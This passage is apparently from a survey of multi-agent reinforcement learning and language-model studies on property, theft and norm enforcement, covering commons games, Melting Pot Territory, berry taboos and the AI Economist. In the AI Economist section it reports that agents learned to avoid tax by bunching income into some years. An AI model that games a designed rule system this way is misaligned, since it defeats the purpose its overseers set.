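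Participants seem to have responded to whether someone lost something rather than applying the law they grew up with, which should have led them to object to some of the copying. They may still have brought this response from home, because many people who live under copyright law see little wrong with copying a film. The experiment separates everyday morality from the law better than it separates either from what people learn in the laboratory.

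Wilson's own theory supports the objection. *Primacy of property or the subordination of property rights* describes property as a custom that every human community teaches its children, so every adult participant would arrive with one. Communities teach different rules, so running the same village with people from several of them would show how much of the outcome depends on what they were taught.

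## The commons and Territory games: learning agents that keep others out

The students in Wilson's experiments already knew what theft was, but a new reinforcement-learning agent knows nothing. If such agents come to leave each other's goods alone, they must have learned to do so from the game. Much of the research on this question goes back to the commons game that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017).

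### Twelve agents and a field of apples

Twelve agents move around a grid and earn a reward for each apple they collect. Apples grow back faster near other apples. At each step, an empty site has a 10% chance of growing an apple if there are more than four apples within two squares, 5% if there are three or four, and 1% if there are one or two. Once agents have collected every apple in an area, nothing grows there again until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

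An agent can walk, turn, stand still or fire a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit. But the target can't collect apples while it is out, and aiming takes time the shooter could have used to collect them.

Each agent learns separately from its own rewards, using a version of Q-learning in which a small neural network replaces the table of scores. The discount factor γ is 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

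Under the growth rule, leaving an apple uneaten can yield more apples later. Suppose a patch has one apple left and four empty sites around it, each with a 1% chance of refilling per step. An agent that always leaves one apple can collect about 0.04 apples per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, those future apples are worth about 4 apples now, compared with 1 for eating the last apple immediately. But if there is a 10% risk at every step that another agent will eat the last apple first, they are worth only about 0.33. Leaving the apple is the better choice only if the risk is below about 3% per step.

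An agent that has the field to itself faces no such risk, and Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably. With twelve agents, individual rewards no longer show what is happening to the group, so they introduced four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards.
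- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a field that agents strip in the first 200 steps gives 200 at most.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play. It is 12 if nobody ever hits anybody.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

At the start of training the agents wander at random and leave most apples uneaten, so the field stays full. They find no use for the beam and soon stop firing it. They also get better at finding dense patches, and by about episode 900 they all harvest as fast as possible, which leaves nothing to eat halfway through each episode. At the low point they collect less than half as many apples as they did when moving at random.

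The recovery begins at about episode 1,500. When apples are very scarce, an agent can gain by hitting a rival that is about to take one. The agents learn this, then begin to fire when apples are less scarce too. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rise to slightly above their original levels.

Conflict restored the stock because it reduced the number of agents harvesting, which gave the apples time to grow back. One hit from the beam removes an agent for only 2.5% of an episode, so keeping an average of three agents out of play requires about 120 hits per episode. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often stripped the field before the episode ended, and sustainability ended up considerably lower.

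This is far from a property norm. The group does better because its members keep removing each other from the game, and it has more conflict than it needs. Late in training, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, however many others used it. Yet the group collected the most when seven agents did not fire. Once more than five agents had stopped firing, each additional agent that stopped helped those still firing and hurt the others that had stopped.

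### One armed agent, and rooms with one entrance

In a second experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to hold a small territory and drive the others off. It moved less and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven stripped the rest of the map, while the armed agent generally kept a healthy stock inside its own area. This fits the example of the last apple, since an agent that can keep rivals away removes the risk that made waiting pointless.

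In a third experiment, every agent could fire, and the maps differed in how easy it was to close off a region. Inequality was higher on the two maps where each region had a single entrance.

| Map | Did the agent that led early in training stay ahead? |
| --- | --- |
| One entrance to each region | For a time, then the others caught up |
| One entrance, and denser apples in one region | Yes, the others never caught up |
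| Three entrances to each region | No early advantage |
| No walls | No early advantage |

The second map recalls Dow and Reed's fertile valley, except that a single agent can hold the best land. Its walls also gave early arrivals an area they could defend, as clumped food did for the people in DeScioli and Wilson's virtual world. The game resets after every episode, so the leading agent could not carry over any apples. Its advantage lasted because it kept what it had learned about guarding an entrance, which is closer to a hunter's skill than to a herder's animals.

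Fighting doesn't always protect the commons. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes a version of the game in Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing learning agents. This version has sixteen agents with beams, and apples grow back more slowly, with at most a 2.5% chance per step. The researchers trained agents by three methods. The table gives the range of average rewards per agent, at one point per apple.

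| | Agents rewarded for their own apples | Agents that share their rewards | Agents moving at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open field | 16 | 51 to 66 | 30 |
| Rooms that one agent can defend | 51 to 99 | 17 to 28 | 0.3 |
| Rooms that need two defenders | 19 to 21 | 20 to 45 | 0.2 |

On the open field, self-interested agents ended up with about half as many apples as agents moving at random, even after a billion steps of training. This version differs from the 2017 one in the number of agents, the growth rates and the learning methods, so it isn't clear which difference prevented a similar recovery. In rooms that one agent could defend, self-interested agents did much better, and better than agents that shared their rewards. These results are averages over all sixteen agents, though, and the ones that reached a room first may have collected most of the apples.

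Rooms that needed two defenders were harder because each agent had to rely on its partner to guard one entrance and not to overharvest. Leibo and colleagues had struggled to teach agents this, but they needed reliable partners for their tests. So they penalized some agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room, until those agents treated the line like a wall. The agents then observed this boundary without anyone firing at them, but the designers had enforced it through the penalty.

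### Claiming walls

Apples disappear when an agent eats them, but the sections of wall that agents claim in Melting Pot's Territory games keep producing rewards. A player claims a section by touching it or hitting it with a short claiming beam. The section then turns that player's colour, which any player nearby can see. After a delay, the holder starts receiving rewards at random, about once every 100 steps.

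Players can take each other's walls by claiming them again. They also have a second beam, for zapping. Two hits destroy a wall permanently, leaving a gap that anyone can walk through. One successful attack on a player removes it for good and makes all its walls unclaimed.

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, changed several of these rules.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
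| Delay before a claimed wall pays | 100 steps | 25 steps |
| Hits that remove a player for good | 1 | 2 |
| Hits that destroy a wall | 2 | 2 |
| Maps | Open, Rooms | Open, Rooms, Inside Out |

The shorter delay roughly doubles the value of a newly claimed wall to an agent with γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in both versions. Such an agent values a wall that already produces rewards at about one reward. It values a newly claimed wall at 0.37 of a reward if the delay is 100 steps and 0.78 if it is 25. In the 2022 version, repainting a wall also restarts the delay, so two neighbours who keep repainting the same wall get no reward from it.

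Of the three maps, Rooms makes peace easiest. Each of nine players starts in its own room, and an invader has to destroy some of the walls it might have claimed. But an invader also leaves its own room empty, which gives another neighbour a reason to invade. In Open, nine players start close together, away from any walls. In Inside Out, five players start around the edge of a maze and work inwards. The maze is different in every episode, so players can't memorise a border and have to settle one each time they meet.

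### Peaceful neighbours and unfamiliar ones

Melting Pot's main purpose is to test agents with partners they did not train with. For Rooms, Leibo and colleagues created "aggressors", which had trained alongside agents that received extra rewards for zapping. The table shows average rewards per agent in the 2021 version for the three learning methods (A3C, OPRE and V-MPO) and two comparisons. The "specialist" trained in the test situation itself.

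| | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Specialist | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With its training partners | 236 | 220 | 54 | – | 10 |
| Eight agents with one aggressor | 186 | 158 | 128 | 204 | 9 |
| One agent among eight aggressors | 27 | 6 | 6 | 273 | 2 |

If each payment is worth one point, a wall claimed at the start of an episode earns a player about 9 points by the end. A score of 236 is equivalent to holding about 26 walls for the whole episode. A3C agents still scored 230 when all nine players were copies of a single agent, so their success did not depend on some being meek and others bold. If the copies had often attacked each other, they would have scored very badly.

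The A3C agents had therefore learned to divide the map peacefully, but could do so only with neighbours that did the same. Among eight aggressors, an A3C agent earned about a ninth of its usual income. The specialist earned more among the aggressors than peaceful agents earned among themselves. Leibo and colleagues explain that aggressors tend to fight each other, so a visitor often does best by waiting for a battle to end and then moving into the space left empty. Unlike agents that follow the Bourgeois strategy, most A3C agents seem to have lost the ability to defend what they hold, or never to have acquired it, because their usual neighbours did not attack them.

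On the Open map, Leibo and colleagues used a different set of strangers, who claimed as many walls as they could, often painted over one another's, and seldom fired. A V-MPO agent visiting eight of them earned 94, compared with 63 among its training partners. These strangers fought little but did not respect one another's claims, so a low rate of fighting does not imply an ownership convention.

The 2022 version added neighbours that do nothing. A visitor to a map full of them can safely claim every wall it reaches and zap the other players. Yet Agapiou and colleagues report that some trained agents with such neighbours on the Rooms map earned less than an agent acting at random. Some also did worse than random on the Inside Out map when visiting neighbours that held moderate territories and mostly tolerated each other. A lone visitor to four aggressors on that map did badly whatever it tried,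 since even a specialist did no better than random.

The result with idle neighbours suggests another explanation for the peace in Rooms. If an agent ignores unclaimed walls next door even when nobody is guarding them, it may be staying in its own room because it hasn't learned that there is anything outside, rather than out of consideration for its neighbours.

### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition held in 2023, with Rooms as one of its four games. More than 100 teams took part, and 23 reached the final evaluation, which used 51 situations the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents on average across the four games.

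A team's score counted only its own agents' rewards, so taking walls from strangers did not lower the score, but fighting among its own agents lowered it a lot. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how five leading teams responded.

The team Marlshmallows wrote its agents' rules by hand. Each agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed pattern, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a stranger. From step 70 the agents broke through walls to take whatever was unclaimed or belonged to strangers. Agents from another team, rookie, recognised each other by first painting only the middle of each of their four walls. In effect, both teams' agents respected their teammates' possessions but not those of strangers.

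The team monkey_king also wrote its rules by hand, and its agent came closer to the Bourgeois strategy. For the first 35 steps, the agent painted its own room and avoided the claiming beam, which might have painted a neighbour's side of the wall. It then kept watch from the middle of the room. If a neighbour painted its walls, it repainted them and painted the neighbour's walls in return. It zapped any neighbour that broke in. After step 100, it took unclaimed walls next to its room. After step 200, it also invaded the room above if most of the walls there were unclaimed.

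Other teams relied on learning but changed the rewards. Tess-v1 gave its agents 1 point for eliminating a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall, and took away 0.05 for destroying one. When nine of its agents trained together, an agent earned nothing for capturing a wall that another of them already held. This removed the motive for stealing from teammates, so if the agents held back from it, they had not worked out that restraint for themselves.

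MeltingTeam's main difficulty was getting agents to explore. With one learning rate, the agents settled into never leaving their own rooms. The team therefore first trained a single agent among idle neighbours, so that it learned to break walls and claim everything, and then added active opponents. This supports the suspicion that some of the peace in Rooms comes from agents that have failed to learn, and it shows that changing a technical setting can determine whether an agent stays in its own room or invades others.

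### Other games of taking and claiming

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents collect two kinds of resource from distant piles and spend long idle periods around a campfire. The game has no special action for trading, but the agents learned to exchange goods and to defend what they were offering from others that would take it and give nothing back. They also developed something like what anthropologists call tolerated theft, in which a holder lets others take things that aren't worth defending. Unlike in the commons game, goods pass between agents, but holders guard their own offers, and tolerating a theft because it isn't worth resisting is different from accepting the taker's claim to the goods.

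Some researchers have made claims secure by changing the scoring. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns Rooms into a race between two players. The first to make a claim that the other does not make at the same moment gains 1 point, the other loses 1, and later claims have no effect. This scoring makes first possession decisive and gives the loser no chance to respect or violate the claim. The paper also uses a harvesting game in which each agent's goal is both to collect an apple and never to be zapped by the beam.

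### Respecting a claim or avoiding a beam

Perolat and colleagues describe the armed agent's territory as "privatized" and compare the agent to an owner in economics who has a reason to conserve. They are right about the incentive, which doesn't depend on why the others stay away. But in this report's terms, the agent was excluding others by force. The other eleven agents stayed out because going in meant losing 25 steps, and they couldn't hit back. The designers had made one agent stronger so that it might be able to keep others out.

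The game also leaves out most of what makes property worth having. Agents eat apples as soon as they collect them, so they can't build up wealth or steal each other's stores. The closest thing to savings is a patch of uneaten apples, which disappears when the episode ends. Territory comes closer, because a claim lasts and others can take it. But a player can't use the points it earns to defend its land or gain more, and nobody can take those points away.

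None of the four measures can show whether agents recognize one another's claims. If intruders learn to keep away from an armed agent, it fires less often and peace rises, just as it would if they had come to accept its claim. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares learning methods on the open commons by average reward, which has the same weakness, because a high average could come from restraint or from well-aimed threats.

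A better test would vary separately whether a wall is claimed and whether anyone nearby can fire. The two explanations then make different predictions for an agent that finds a wall it could take:

| | If it avoids the beam | If it respects claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclaimed wall, armed neighbour close by | Stays away | Takes it |
| Claimed wall, holder unable to fire | Takes it | Leaves it alone |

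The agents would first have to show that they leave their rooms to take unclaimed walls when nobody is around. Otherwise the test would count MeltingTeam's agents as respectful when they merely stay in their rooms. An agent may also avoid a neighbour's colour only because it used to get zapped near walls of that colour. The researchers could check this by including some players whose beams never worked, so their colours never signalled danger.

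An agent that passed might still not be following an ownership convention, because in a convention holders do defend what they have. To test for one, all players would need working beams. Researchers could place two agents in each other's rooms, with the walls already painted in the new occupants' colours, and see whether each gave way where it had previously stood its ground. They could also start the holder with one hit already taken. Under the 2022 rules, the next hit would put it out, so an unhurt intruder would have a clear advantage. If the intruder still gave way, it would be responding to more than relative strength. Melting Pot already includes idle neighbours, and painting their rooms before the start would suffice for a first version of the test.

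## Berry taboos: learning agents that punish rule-breakers

In the commons and Territory games, an agent that fired at an intruder was defending its own ground or removing a rival. A property norm also requires bystanders to punish those who steal from others. A self-interested learner has little reason to do this, since aiming a beam takes time it could spend eating.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how learning agents come to punish offences that do them no harm. The rules concerned food instead of property, which made offenders much easier to spot.

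### The poisonous berry

Eight agents at a time walk around a grid and eat berries of 24 colours, earning 4 points per berry. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't compete for them. The pink ones are poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry, and it can't see anything that explains why.

If an agent eats a berry every ten steps, the poison reduces its reward by 0.3 points per step after the delay. With the game's discount factor of 0.99, that loss equals about 11 points at the moment of eating, while the berry brings only 4. An agent that understood the connection would leave pink berries alone, but agents without any rule never learned to do so. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about ten other berries. Training also cuts its experience into stretches of 100 steps, so the berry and its effect fall in different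 stretches.

In a second condition, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the view of all the others, though not in its own. Every agent had a beam, and the payoffs for a hit depended on the target:

| | Agent that fires | Agent it hits | Whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target has eaten a taboo berry | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Target has broken no rule | −20 | −35 | −55 |

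Firing therefore increases an agent's reward only if more than about 57% of its hits land on offenders. A hit also removes the mark, so no agent can get a second reward for punishing the same offence.

In a third condition, the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same mark and payoffs, which they call a "silly rule". The rule seems wasteful, because every justified hit lowers the group's total by 20 points and enforcing this taboo prevents no poisoning.

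The agents consistently learned to stop firing at innocent agents first, then got better at hitting offenders, and only then began to avoid taboo berries. Avoidance came last because a harmless taboo berry brings 4 points and a hit takes away 35, so eating the berry is worthwhile as long as the chance of a hit is below about 11%.

Both sets of rules left the groups better off than no rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The pointless rule also helped agents learn the useful one faster. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and compared their total rewards in ten equal stretches of training. Populations with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth and fifth stretches (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003). Their lead in the sixth (p = 0.022) was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons, and later stretches showed no clear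 difference in reward. In those later stretches, though, populations with the extra taboo ate fewer taboo berries in total, despite having twice as many kinds to avoid.

### Practice, and who pays for it

Köster and colleagues explain the result by the extra practice agents get at punishing. Agents punish in the same way whatever the rule, by noticing an offender's changed colour, chasing it and firing, but they have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. A second taboo produces more offenders early in training, so agents become competent punishers sooner, which makes it easier for everyone to learn what to avoid.

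Some of the evidence fits this well. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more at first spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance. The researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object and timed how quickly they approached it. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to fire at an offender and slower to eat a pink berry.

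An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that some populations with one taboo went back to firing at agents that hadn't broken it, while none with two taboos did. The second taboo tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or the poison took longer to act, though the benefit didn't rise steadily with either.

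The practice carries over so easily partly because every offence leaves the same mark. Enforcing a dress code may get people used to confronting each other, but it doesn't teach them to recognise a theft.

A more basic objection is that the designers rewarded the agents for punishing. Each punishment earned 15 points, almost as much as four berries, and Köster and colleagues concede that this was a "hefty reward". This is third-party punishment in the strict sense, but the punishers resemble bounty hunters more than neighbours who make sacrifices to uphold a rule. Agents stopped firing soonest in the condition without taboos, where they lost 20 points for every hit they made.

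The researchers suggest possible sources of such a reward in human groups. A victim might repay someone who helps, or the group might punish shirkers, the members who fail to punish. They expect that their agents would learn to fire at shirkers if the game marked them too. That seems likely, but somebody would then have to reward agents for firing at shirkers.

Punishment by bystanders may not always be worthwhile. In the simulations of *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), learning agents cooperated more when bystanders punished than when victims did, but groups in which victims punished had the highest total reward.

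### Learning what the group disapproves of

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets the agents decide what counts as an offence, whereas the program decided this in the berry game. Each agent has a classifier, a separate neural network that takes a single image of another agent and predicts whether the group would fire at it. The classifier learns from a public record of every time one agent had another in range and whether it fired.

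The agent then gets a small internal reward for firing at a target that its classifier predicts the group will punish. It gets a penalty twice as large for firing at any other target, and no reward or penalty if it doesn't fire.

One of the two test games has sixteen agents and a field of red, green and blue berries, which they can replant in any colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so a field of one colour yields three times as many berries as an even mixture. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half favour green in the same way. All the agents would rather eat than plant. They take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey once they eat, so those that eat without planting are easy to recognise. In the other game, agents must clean a river with two kinds of pollution, and they do best when they all remove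 the same kind.

Agents with the classifier did better than ordinary learners in both games. In the berry field, the leading colour covered more than half of the patches on average, and total rewards were higher even after subtracting penalties for being hit. The agents fired at least as often as ordinary learners, and more often in the river game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they fired at.

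Different groups settled on different colours, and some chose blue, which nobody prefers. Suppose each agent gets one berry from an evenly mixed field, worth 1.33 points on average. An all-red field would give everyone three berries, worth 6 points to half the agents and 3 to the rest, or 4.5 on average. An all-blue field would give everyone 3 points. A blue group therefore scores a third less than a red one, but still much more than a group that can't agree. If agents happen to plant blue early on and fire at idlers, their classifiers learn to classify blue as approved, and the habit reinforces itself. As with the Bourgeois rule and its reverse, a group can get stuck with whichever convention gains an early lead.

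The designers still gave the agents a motive to punish whatever the group punished. Agents could also gain by knocking out a competitor for a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues think the first patterns their classifiers learned may have been as simple as firing at anyone near a visible berry. If so, these norms grew out of fights over food.

The gains were also fragile, and faded unless the researchers stopped the classifiers from learning after a fixed time. One possible reason is that once agents stop committing an offence, the record contains no new examples of it and the network stops classifying it as one. Making the record private reduced the gains less. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed themselves still outperformed ordinary learners, though by a smaller margin.

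### Working out rules from what others leave alone

Agents can learn rules from what others refrain from doing, as well as from punishment. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) designed agents that do this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Each agent starts with 68 candidate rules and gives each one a probability of 5%. It assumes that everyone follows the same rules, and updates each rule's probability according to how well that rule explains the behavior it sees.

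For example, one candidate rule forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Suppose a hungry agent would walk past such an apple 20% of the time without the rule and 95% of the time with it. An observer that sees a hungry agent walk past once raises its belief in the rule from 5% to 20%. After four such sightings, its belief reaches about 96%, just above the level at which Oldenburg and Tan's agents start to obey.

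A newcomer watching three experienced agents learned most of their five rules within 300 steps, whereas agents learning by trial and error need millions. It found 83% of the rules the experienced agents followed, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. In some runs, newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. Someone studying property could similarly mistake a lack of interest in goods for respect for ownership.

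In another experiment, three agents started without any rules, tried some out and treated each other's trials as evidence. The ten rules that emerged most often included rules against entering other agents' property, but also a rule against moving while facing east. The map already showed which territory belonged to each agent, and the designers had given the agents an internal penalty for breaking a rule, equal to the value of an apple. The agents' restraint depended on this penalty, because no agent punished another.

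As new agents replaced those that died, a ban on overharvesting survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because agents kept switching rules and abandoning long tasks. Punishing thieves would also be a duty, and newcomers could observe it only when somebody stole.

### Language models in a fishing village

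*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a village of language models that share a lake. In each round, every villager chooses how hard to fish, eats a fixed amount, and may give up some of its own payoff to reduce that of a villager who has broken the village's standards. The villagers then propose a community policy in their own words and vote on it. They see each other's effort and payoffs, but nobody tells them how the fish grow back.

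Each villager also starts with a personal belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for a selfish villager. The lake holds at most 300 fish. Ten villagers can indefinitely sustain a catch of at most 15 fish per round in the harsh version and 45 in the rich version. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first villager starves, or after 50 rounds.

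In the harsh version, altruistic starting beliefs helped villages run by the larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Villages run by smaller models failed early whatever their starting beliefs. In the rich version, villages of smaller models often lasted longer with selfish beliefs, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1's villages often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4's usually ended after about 30 rounds. Model choice accounted for 28% of the variation in survival in the rich version, and the mix of altruists and selfish villagers for only 2%. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the size of the differences.

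The study gives little evidence on whether punishment helped the language models, because Gupta and colleagues never switched it off for them. When they ran the village with simple rule-following programs and switched off punishment after 15 rounds, the fish ran out sooner. The language models also didn't have to invent punishment, because the prompt offered it as an option and explained what it was for.

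*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) comes closer to testing disinterested punishment. A GPT-4o agent watched one player keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. The punisher loses money, unlike in the berry game. The agent punished every time when it had no assigned personality. Agents with personalities punished less often when nobody would find out, but many still did. The set-up copies a well-known experiment with people, so GPT-4o may have been repeating its training data.

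Punishment works less well among some other agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in a game of contributing to a common fund, the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents. At three model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. A property norm would not last long if bystanders punished those who followed it.

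### Why a theft is harder to see than a pink berry

In the berry game, an agent only needs to see another agent's current colour to punish it. Vinitsky and colleagues compare such cues to the chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie, which reveals the theft to people who didn't see it. The chocolate isn't proof of theft, though, because a child who was given the cookie would have it on her face too.

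An agent that punishes theft has to know who held the good before and whether that holder agreed to part with it. It can't learn either fact just from seeing someone carry a jar of grain. It needs memory or a record to identify the previous holder, and it has to tell a theft from a gift or a sale, even though the jar may move between the same two agents in the same way. Sometimes it also needs to know about earlier events, as when a victim takes a jar back from the thief. In medieval Iceland, which Köster and colleagues cite as an example of enforcement without officials, people could take an outlaw's property without penalty, so whether a taking was wrong depended on an earlier verdict.

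In the Territory games, the colour painted on a wall shows only its present holder, so a bystander who arrives just after the wall changes hands can't tell that it was taken. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs a visible cue, and suggest giving it a short video of the events before each punishment. That might show a jar being snatched, but it wouldn't show a loan agreed the day before.

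Mistakes would also make punishment less rewarding. Suppose goods change hands 100 times and 10 of these transfers are thefts. A bystander recognises 90% of the thefts but mistakes 10% of the honest transfers for theft. With the berry game's payoffs, it would gain 135 points by punishing nine thieves and lose 180 by punishing nine innocent agents, so it would learn to leave everyone alone. If it misjudged only 5% of honest transfers, it would come out 45 points ahead. But if punishment then reduced thefts to 2 in 100 transfers, almost three-quarters of the agents it suspected would be innocent and it would lose 71 points, so enforcement would weaken as thefts became rarer. The berry game avoids this problem because its marks are never wrong.

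Theft is in one respect easier to police than eating a taboo berry, because the victim can complain. In Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's virtual village, victims didn't need to, because the software announced every taking in red. Agents that relied on complaints would have to learn which ones to believe. Language-model agents can read a written record of who held a good and whether they agreed to give it up, but they must still judge who owns it.

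## Simulated economies in which theft is impossible

In many simulated economies, the program lists what each agent holds, so nobody has to judge who owns a good. No agent can take anything off another agent's list. An agent can store goods or coins for as long as the simulation lasts without guarding them. In the planting example, s, the probability of keeping the harvest, would equal 1 without the agent doing anything to protect it.

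Researchers can use a simulated economy in which theft is impossible to study how unequal agents become when property is secure, but not how property becomes secure, because the designers built that security into the rules. Each economy's rules are still worth checking, since agents that can't steal may be able to block one another or destroy things.

### Gatherers and builders

A team led from Salesforce Research built the AI Economist to design tax policies. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described a first version with four agents in *The AI Economist* (2020) and extended it to ten agents in a 2021 paper with the same title.

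The agents walk around a grid for 1,000 steps and collect wood and stone. An agent can spend one unit of each to build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its skill. Agents can also trade wood and stone for coins in a market that matches offers automatically and rejects any offer that an agent couldn't honour. Each agent learns to maximise a score that rises with its coins and falls with the work it does. In the 2021 version the discount factor γ is 0.998, which corresponds to a horizon of 500 steps.

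Of the 50 actions in that version, 4 move the agent, 44 place an offer to buy or sell, 1 builds a house and 1 does nothing. None takes wood, stone or coins from another agent.

In the 2020 version, the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Nobody assigned them occupations, but the two least skilled learned to gather and sell materials, the most skilled spent nearly all its time building, and their incomes ended up far apart.

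Starting places matter as well as skill. In some of the 2021 maps, impassable water separates a half with wood and stone from a half with only stone. The water keeps agents who start on the poorer side out of the richer one, as the insiders in Dow and Reed's valley keep outsiders out, but nobody has to stand guard. They can still buy wood through the market.

Unlike people in early villages, the agents inherit nothing and start every run with no coins. Coins can buy materials but not skill, so rich agents have few ways to use their wealth to get richer. Zheng and colleagues also chose the agents' skills and the effort that work takes so that incomes would roughly match the shape of the 2018 US distribution, which means the amount of inequality is partly an input.

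### What the learned taxes changed

Only the government in this economy can take an agent's coins. A second learning system, the planner, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the program shares out the revenue equally. In the main experiments of 2020, the planner learned to maximise total income multiplied by equality. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that the coefficient reaches 1 when one of the four agents holds everything.

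Compared with no taxes, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%, so the product of the two rose by about 31%. That product was also 16% higher than under a standard tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Income fell partly because taxes, much like a risk of theft, discourage work by reducing how much an agent expects to keep of what it earns.

Taxes on high earners also affected agents that earned too little to pay them. In the 2021 version, when the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins was higher, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the gatherers' incomes fell with them.

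The agents also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose, with invented rates, that the first 40 coins earned each year are tax-free, the next 120 are taxed at 50%, and anything above 160 is taxed at 10%. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 76.

The best tax depends on the aim. In the 2021 version, Saez's formula always beat a copy of US federal rates on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer agents, but it often did worse on income multiplied by equality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same general point and adds that the ranking assumes agents don't respond in ways the program leaves out. Hiding income and stealing would be two such responses.

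### Houses as fences

Houses are a partial exception to the security of this economy. An agent can walk through its own houses but not through another agent's, so a row of houses works like a fence that only its builder can cross. Unlike the walls in the Territory games, this fence doesn't have to be defended, because no action removes a house.

When Zheng and colleagues recruited people online to play a similar game for money in groups of four, some players used houses to block others from reaching wood and stone or to trap them in corners. The trained agents didn't do this. Excluding others with a barrier leaves their stored goods untouched, but it can stop them from getting more.

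The designers had switched off trading for the human players after failing to find an interface that was easy enough to use, so the comparison is not a fair test of people against software. Without trading, a person who shut out a gatherer did not lose a supplier the way a trained agent would. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains the blocking, and training the agents without a market would show how much.

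### Learning to barter

The AI Economist had built-in coins and a market. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) studied whether agents could learn to exchange goods without money. In its game, Fruit Market, five apple farmers and five banana farmers move around a map of fruit trees. An apple farmer always gets fruit at a ripe apple tree but has only a 5% chance per step at a banana tree. It earns 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. These odds and rewards are reversed for banana farmers.

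A player owns fruit once it enters their inventory. Picked fruit never spoils, and no player can take it from another. Nobody owns the trees, and a player can keep others off one only by standing on its square, since two players can't share a square.

A player can advertise an offer, such as two apples for one banana. If another player within four squares is advertising a compatible offer, the program swaps the fruit immediately, so neither player can take the other's fruit without giving up its own.

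After training, apple farmers produced mostly apples and ate mostly bananas, and banana farmers did the reverse. When both kinds of tree were equally common, the farmers exchanged fruit one for one. Doubling the number of one kind of tree changed the rate to about three of the plentiful fruit for two of the other. On maps where apples and bananas grew in different regions, prices differed between regions, and some agents learned to profit by carrying fruit from one region to another.

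Agents with the same abilities sometimes earned different amounts. In an area with few trees, two banana farmers that also bought fruit to resell averaged 1,289 and 1,185 points per episode, while two others that sold only their own bananas averaged 941 and 927.

The gap between the two kinds of farmer grew when Johanson and colleagues added an action that accepted the best offer nearby. Banana farmers averaged almost 1,500 points and apple farmers just over 1,000, although both kinds of tree were equally common. The apple farmers had learned to accept offers, which is easier than learning to make them, and the banana farmers had then learned to ask for more. The apple farmers therefore traded on bad terms even though nobody could steal their fruit. In each of 14 runs with different numbers of trees, only one kind of farmer ended up making offers, and the price moved in its favour.

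### What the designers had to add

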